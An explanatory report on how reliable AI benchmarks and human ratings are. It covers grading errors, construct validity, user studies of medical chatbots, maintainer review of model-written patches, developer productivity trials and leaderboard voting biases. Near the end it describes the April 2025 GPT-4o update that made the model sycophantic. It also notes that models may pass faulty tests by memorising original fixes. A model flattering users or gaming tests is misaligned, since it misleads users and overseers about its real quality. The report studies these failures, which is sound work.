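*CodeAssay* (2026), which introduces a set of programming tasks, measured grading errors in both directions. After an audit of 135 of the tasks, 1,890 stored programs were regraded and 170 verdicts (9%) changed. Of these programs, 83 had passed but should have failed, and 87 had failed but should have passed. Because the errors nearly cancelled out, the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. An average can therefore look stable while many individual grades are wrong, which is a problem for developers who compare checkpoints question by question.

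Programs that check short answers err mostly by being too strict. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that when rule-based programs accept an answer to a mathematics problem, they are right at least 99% of the time. But on average they accept only 86 to 93% of the correct answers, and only 35 to 58% on general science questions.

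Strict tests can also affect training, because developers reward models for solving similar tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set modelled on SWE-bench. To confirm a suspected fault, a coding agent wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed from the original fix in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. The researchers concluded that the tests for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, rejected a valid solution. A model trained on such tasks may be rewarded for guessing the original programmer's choices.

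### Why faults matter most near the top

Suppose 16.4% of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution, as in the rough calculation for SWE-bench Verified, and the other tasks are sound. The faulty tasks then account for a larger share of a better model's failures.

| Sound tasks solved | Reported score | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.8% | 28% |
| 80% | 66.9% | 50% |
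| 95% | 79.4% | 80% |
| 100% | 83.6% | 100% |

Developers can learn a lot from the failures of the weakest model in the table, but most of the failures of a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks come from mistakes in the benchmark.

Faulty tasks can also put the best models in the wrong order. A model that solves 99% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones scores 82.8%. A weaker model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, but has memorised enough original fixes to pass a quarter of the faulty ones, scores 83.5%. These errors favour the model that has memorised more of the test, whereas random errors in an answer key usually leave a ranking intact.

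Researchers also tend to discover faults when scores are high, because an unfair failure doesn't stand out when models fail most tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an example from CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Once scores were near the top, researchers could examine the benchmark's validity more closely, and they released a corrected version.

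Models' results can also help people find faults in other benchmarks. Koyejo and his colleague Truong used statistics to pick out questions that unusually many models got wrong, then had a language model assess them before people reviewed them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that 84% of the questions the method flagged in nine benchmarks had real faults. This figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed.

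After the repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the tasks (99.4%). The benchmark is now fairer, but it barely distinguishes the leading models. Dan and colleagues therefore selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, though even these don't separate the top four systems. They argue that the full set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for detecting when an update has broken something. The 99.4% may be somewhat too high. The team kept nearly all the old tests, so some incomplete solutions may still pass, and the models could have learned the published fixes during training.

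### Error rates in Humanity's Last Exam

Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* states that 30% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are wrong. HLE is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI. The 30% figure appears to come from FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for science. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used its own AI agent and outside experts to check only 321 chemistry and biology questions, about an eighth of the total. Published research contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation.

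The way the makers chose the questions probably increased the error rate. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they rejected any question that leading models could answer. This favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong answer keys and models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 sound questions remain, but all 50 faulty ones may stay. The error rate would then rise from 5% to 21% before any person reviews the questions.

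Experts reviewed the HLE questions, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The makers also invited corrections from the public after the release. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded to FutureHouse by adding a new check of biology, chemistry and health questions to their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule the makers consider closer to FutureHouse's method. They add that experts often disagree on difficult questions in these fields.

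Other checks have found errors in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the answer key gave wrong or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, depends on a maximum number of load cycles, which engineers commonly set at either one million or ten million. The answer key assumes ten million, so a model that uses one million gets no credit.

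The largest review comes from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores, so the 1,143 revised questions had not all been graded incorrectly.

Their results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on items with a revised question or answer and 10.0 points on the whole text-only benchmark. If the whole gain came from the revised items, they make up 10.0/38.0, or about 26%, of that benchmark. The other models' results give 24 to 29%. Some revisions only corrected notation, while the uncertain questions may contain further errors. Surge's 30% is therefore too high to state as an established figure for all of HLE, but the benchmark still has a serious problem with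 errors.

### HellaSwag and IFEval

Surge also claims that 36% of HellaSwag contains errors. In this older benchmark, a model reads the start of a short scene and chooses the most likely continuation. The figure comes from Surge's own review, so it isn't independent support for the company's case, but its example is easy to check. In a scene about a lacrosse match, the official answer has the men running from side to side and trying to score, and misspells "field" as "ield". Another option, in which they run around a field playing lacrosse, is just as sensible. Independent researchers have also found typing errors and equally good options in HellaSwag. When they removed the question text or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. That result casts doubt on whether the benchmark measures common sense, though it doesn't confirm the 36% figure.

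Surge has a different objection to IFEval. It disputes the test's construct validity, meaning whether the test measures what it is meant to measure, rather than the accuracy of the grading. IFEval uses instructions chosen so that a program can verify them, such as how often a letter must appear. A program can count the letter n without error, so the grade is correct.

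## Whether benchmark scores predict what users get

A benchmark with sound questions and accurate grading can still be a poor guide to what people get from a model. Its tasks may differ from what people ask for. It usually leaves out the user, who has to explain the problem and decide what to do with the answer. An average score can also hide inconsistency, such as a model answering the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

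### What benchmarks test and what people ask

OpenAI and outside economists reported in a September 2025 study that nearly 80% of ChatGPT use was for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 4% of messages concerned programming. Anthropic reported the same year that coding was the most common use of Claude, so a coding benchmark covers much more of what people want from Claude than from ChatGPT.

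Few published benchmarks resemble everyday requests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then removed those that didn't introduce a new benchmark or meet the other criteria. For each remaining paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence supported its claims.

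Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a database query. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. About 37% used stand-ins for real work, such as exam questions. To score the answers, 81% relied at least partly on an exact match with an answer key, which is little help when the task is to make an email friendlier. Only 13% used any human ratings.

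The abilities being tested were often vague. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

People can draw broader conclusions from a well-defined test than it supports. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school arithmetic problems. They are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to solve the problems. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

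The review describes only what papers reported, but a benchmark may predict real use well even if its makers never checked. It also doesn't cover newer tests built from professional work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The experts' judgments were only moderately consistent. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

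Researchers can also test validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. Benchmarks meant to measure the same trait should rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different traits. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety trait each was supposed to measure, then compared how they ranked the models.

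Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, the rankings from "reasoning" tests were about as similar to those from "knowledge" tests as they were to one another, so someone who picks a model for its high reasoning score may be picking one that is strong in general. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the accuracy rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, and they could raise it by improving the model's reasoning without making its answers to users less biased.

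These comparisons can't show which benchmark is wrong when two disagree, because both may use a defensible definition of bias. Desai and colleagues also left out tests that need human graders or several turns of conversation, and those tests may be closer to ordinary use.

Burnham is more optimistic about how far scores generalise. In the conversation for Epoch AI, he recalls that around 2019 it wasn't clear that benchmarks correlated with anything. He now finds coding agents useful even for work that doesn't obviously resemble the benchmark tasks. He says this may be partly because AI companies train their models on many more kinds of task than outsiders see.

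### Medical advice in users' hands

About one in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, and leading models do very well on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether users benefit from the models' medical knowledge. Bean, at the University of Oxford, also led the review of construct validity.

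Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice.

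The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition when it worked alone and when it talked to a participant.

| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models did alone. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The models working alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

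Participants often gave the models too little information and had trouble picking out the correct suggestions from the replies. Researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and only seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

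The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

The models' scores on exam questions had little correlation with these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

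Developers sometimes simulate the user with a second model. Bean and colleagues also tried this, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success in a given scenario had no relation to how well people did in it. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

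The participants were imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take more care over the answer. The data are from autumn 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. A newer model might ask better questions, but a higher MedQA score would be poor evidence that it does. Medical training may not solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

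### Patches that pass tests and patches that maintainers accept

On SWE-bench Verified, a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) counts as correct if it passes the tests. In a real project, it must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide what goes into the code. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

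The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's taste or the artificial setting. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers approve them on 24%. The adjusted approval rate is 24/0.68, or about 35%, and the gap between the pass rate and the approval rate shrinks from 36 points to 25.

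The actual gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness. The adjustment assumes that this strictness affects human and AI patches equally. The adjustment may be unfair to the models if the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

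Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, which incomplete tests can miss. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that no test of the program's behaviour would detect.

This difference matters to a developer comparing versions of a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks, and the later Claude Opus 4 passed on 60. The share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly rose, because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 63 tasks, but more of its patches met the maintainers' standards. The benchmark therefore overstated the first upgrade's benefit to maintainers and missed most of the second's.

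The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Newer models may do better, but in this study a 60% pass rate did not mean that a project could use 60% of the patches.

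Reviewing the extra code also takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events, including code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

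### Whether AI tools save developers time

The time a programmer saves by using a model depends both on whether the model can solve the task and on how long the programmer spends writing the request, waiting, and checking and correcting the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured this whole process in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools.

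Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Neither the developers' estimates nor benchmark scores indicated this slowdown; leading models at the time could solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

The trial involved a few experts working on code they knew very well, and its tools are now nearly two years old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but the results were hard to interpret. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured average gain will be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to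 $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much. TFD (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum. Both estimates have the same problem of who took part.

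A much larger estimate comes from Anthropic's own output. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code hasn't become wordier. The second assumption is doubtful because METR's maintainers had rejected some AI patches for being verbose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

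A newer study design compares people using different models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8/4.4). This directly measures which model helps people more, though so far on only one task.

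### Getting it right every time

Someone who uses a model for routine work needs it to succeed on nearly every attempt. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question in a set correctly, and its errors are independent. It then has about an 89% chance of answering four in a row correctly (0.97 to the fourth power) and about a 54% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly.

Real errors may not be independent. Two models can have the same average score even if one occasionally fails on any question and the other always fails on the same few. The table compares these two extremes for a developer who asks each question four times.

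| Pattern of errors | Average score | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of failing on every question | 97% | Over 99.99% | 89% |
| Always fails on the same 3% of questions | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A user can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but can't predict occasional failures. Pass@k doesn't reveal these failures because it counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

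Google DeepMind built a benchmark around the stricter measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, some with pictures. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

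The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and succeeded on 100% of the families when allowed several chances. But when they had to succeed consistently across both the variations and repeated attempts, they averaged only 85.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. This resembles the first row of the table more than the second, since the models could solve these problems but did not do so every time. Weaker models were far less consistent. Among 12 models from the three leading American companies, all scored at least 98.5% when allowed several chances, but the lowest score for consistency was 18.6%.

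These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks, since the questions were chosen partly because models had failed them. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if failing it would seem absurd to an ordinary person. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with those questions than with text questions.

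Infrequent faults can also escape a developer's own tests. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults in its infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. For example, a few replies in English contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. The company's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, which Anthropic said was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

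An average score is poor at detecting faults like these. If a fault ruins 1% of answers, it lowers a benchmark score by at most one point. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a drop that small is usually within the standard error, so a developer would have no reason to notice it. In a service that answers ten million requests a day, the same fault would ruin 100,000 answers daily. The developer's test may also not run on the faulty machines at all.

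### Evidence that benchmarks do predict human ratings

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025), a study carried out largely at Meta, provides the most direct evidence in favour of benchmarks. It compared 160 benchmark scores with human ratings of four Llama 2 chat models. The prompts covered ordinary uses, such as asking how to make minestrone or how to word a complaint about a parked car more kindly. Raters compared each Llama answer with one from GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. A total of 2,104 people took part, and at least three judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations.

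On most benchmarks, models that scored higher also got better human ratings in nearly every broad category. Some of the best predictors, including parts of MMLU, were multiple-choice tests that look nothing like a conversation. HellaSwag also predicted human ratings well despite its errors. If those errors are random, they don't necessarily change how the benchmark ranks models.

Benchmark scores had little relation, however, to ratings for language assistance and open question answering, two common uses of chatbots. For safety and for prompts designed to elicit dishonest or harmful answers, models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to elicit such answers from more capable models, or that the safety benchmarks are poor.

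The study has many ratings but only four models, all different sizes of the same one. Larger models in a family tend to be better at almost everything, so any measure that rises with size will correlate with human ratings. The number of parameters might have predicted the ratings about as well as MMLU did. The study can't show whether benchmarks would correctly rank two models of the same size from different companies, or two checkpoints that differ only in their post-training.

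Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from the benchmark scores. They fitted a formula to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this for each model in turn. Most predictions were close, but with about 150 scores and only three models to learn from, countless formulas would have fitted equally well. The researchers warn against reading too much into the result. They also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but three is the most that data from four models could have shown.

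The results still suggest that benchmark scores are related to what people like. They are good evidence that a large improvement in general ability will show up in both measures, but weaker evidence about small improvements. They don't show whether the answers were useful, because the raters were choosing between replies that they didn't have to act on.

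## How far human judgments can be trusted

Checking a benchmark against human ratings is useful only if the ratings are sound. Surge AI calls human evaluation the gold standard, which is partly true by definition, since the only way to learn what people prefer is to observe or ask them. But developers also rely on raters to judge which answer is correct or more useful, and raters can be wrong about that.

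### Experts and crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice of human judges matters, using MultiPref, a set of 10,461 side-by-side comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so the analysis concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The two groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group saw a tie.

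The 9.2% is probably too low for the whole set, because pairs on which each group agrees internally tend to be easier. When Jha included all the pairs, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties within a group. The result was similar in a second dataset, MT-Bench, whose authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 pairs. Both groups were presumably knowledgeable, so much of the disagreement may arise because different people were asked, rather than because crowd workers lack skill.

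Jha's ranking of the six models was the same with experts as with crowd workers, because most of the reversals cancelled out. Replacing the experts with crowd workers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours in the ranking trade places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the closest neighbours were 0.8 points apart. Jha puts their chance of trading places at 38%, so the unchanged ranking was partly due to luck.

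Jha then estimated how likely models would be to trade places on a longer leaderboard covering the same range of win rates. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, each pair of neighbours has just under a 20% chance of trading places. With nine such pairs, the chance of at least one swap is about 1 − 0.802⁹, or 86%. The same method gives 28% for six models and more than 99.9% for twenty.

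These figures count even a single swap between two nearly equal models as a change, so they are less alarming than they may seem. They matter most to a developer comparing two similar checkpoints, whose order could depend on who judged them. Individual verdicts are even less reliable, and developers use them to train models and to check model judges. Jha tested three model judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A developer who reports that a model judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify whether those humans were crowd workers or experts.

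### Voters on a public leaderboard

The operators of a preference leaderboard have little control over who votes or what they ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming, compared with about 4% of messages to ChatGPT. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner on 79% of those, although the two replies often hardly differed. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

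Votes on greetings make up less than 1% of the total, so they can't distort the rankings much by themselves. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena also keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal.

Voters' tastes differ even when the data is clean. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 115,000 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how strongly people value accuracy, length, formatting and other features, and how much these tastes vary. It then simulated users choosing among ten models. For 53% of the simulated users, the best model was not the one that was best for the average user, so a leaderboard that correctly reports the average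 preference can still recommend the wrong model to half its readers.

### Rising standards

Raters' standards can also change over time. Chatbot Arena lets voters choose one answer, call a tie, or declare both answers bad. Choosing one answer requires only a comparison, but declaring both bad is an absolute judgment that depends on the voter's standard for an acceptable answer.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models that did not change during that time, because each model was either a dated, fixed version or had parameters that anyone could download. Voters didn't know which models they were judging. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole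 period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The comparisons were much steadier. Over more than seven months in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the beginning. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval for the total change ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but there were few votes and few models then.

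Chen and colleagues looked for explanations other than stricter voters:

| Possible explanation | Check | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Changes to the website | Measure the trend only between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
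| Different voters | Compare each voter with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare the same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |

Newcomers also became stricter, with each month's group 1.25 points more likely than the previous month's to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Seeing an especially strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so the change seems to come from long experience with improving AI. The site's models improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

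The public records contain no text from the prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters expected more or noticed more faults. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen at a different rate since then.

Raters can become stricter over time, and one way to correct for this is to keep asking them to judge a few reference models that never change. Suppose raters reject 15% of a product's answers in January and 24% in June, while their rejection rate for the reference models' answers rises from 20% to 28%. Stricter judging then probably accounts for eight points of the product's nine-point increase, and only one point is evidence that the product got worse.

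Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen unchanged models. Without correction, seventeen appeared to be getting worse. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction isn't perfect, because even an unchanged model has to answer new questions. Saving the answers as well as the models would provide a stricter reference. Users may also have come to need better answers, in which case the uncorrected figure describes their satisfaction more accurately. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

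### Accuracy and length

Fradkin and colleagues had a model judge score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and other features affected the votes. A typical voter would choose an answer scoring 7 over an otherwise similar one scoring 3 73% of the time, but would choose a perfect answer over one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one would win 60% of the time, a slightly larger effect than raising accuracy from 7 to 10.

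Voters punish badly wrong answers but are much more tolerant of smaller errors. An estimated 16% of them gave accuracy no weight, though this estimate assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. The accuracy scores came from a language model. When a stronger model rescored some of the answers, the two models agreed about 81% of the time on whether accuracy was low, medium or high. Errors in the scores would probably make voters seem less interested in accuracy than they are.

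The votes provide little evidence that people reward confident wording for its own sake. Tentative hedging reduced an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%, and a more assertive kind of hedging to about 49%. Confidence may matter more when raters can't check an answer. The review *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that models trained on human feedback can sound confident even when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more favourably.

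### Statistical control for style

Leaderboards can try to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that ran Chatbot Arena did this. It added style to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of model i beating model j became

1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))).

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. LMSYS estimated these effects and the models' scores together. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers, because 20 extra words change a short answer much more than a long one. It then put the features on a common scale.

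Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer in relative terms would win about 56% of the time. If a model's answers are always longer than a rival's by that amount and it wins 58% of the votes, the formula predicts that it would win about 52% with answers of equal length, so length would account for most of its lead.

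The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added tone and emoji to the correction for Chatbot Arena in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, though much of this advantage could have come from other differences between the answers. Tone had a far smaller effect than length when the correction included both.

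Style control shows which models depend on presentation for their rank, but it can't show whether voters were wrong to reward that presentation. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often better. If stronger models tend to write longer answers for good reasons, style control removes some of their real advantage.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined how style relates to votes on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They used 127,092 French-language votes on 116 models and adjusted for length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to about 53%. A more varied vocabulary had a somewhat stronger association. Adjusting for all these features moved 36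 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

The adjusted ranking did not match benchmarks better than the original. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with Epoch AI's index of general capability on the 38 models they shared. The rank correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop after adjusting for formatting alone was small enough to be due to chance. Agreement with benchmarks is also an imperfect test of a measure meant to capture what benchmarks miss. To separate the appeal of formatting from the quality of an answer, researchers would need to show people the same content in different formats. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

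### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Evidence on whether raters reward flattery is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which agreement with the user's existing beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But in experiments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic of two answers only about half the time, while model judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. People may like agreement more in conversations about their own lives than when judging someone else's conversation.

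In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from people's own conversations, memory and more recent data. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main training reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The expert testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, and some disliked its new tone and style. The users in the A/B test were instead reacting to replies they had just received, and a user who enjoys one flattering reply may still be worse off after a month of them. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over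 time.

Within two days of the release, OpenAI concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and later withdrew the update. It has since said that trusting the A/B test over the testers was "the wrong call".

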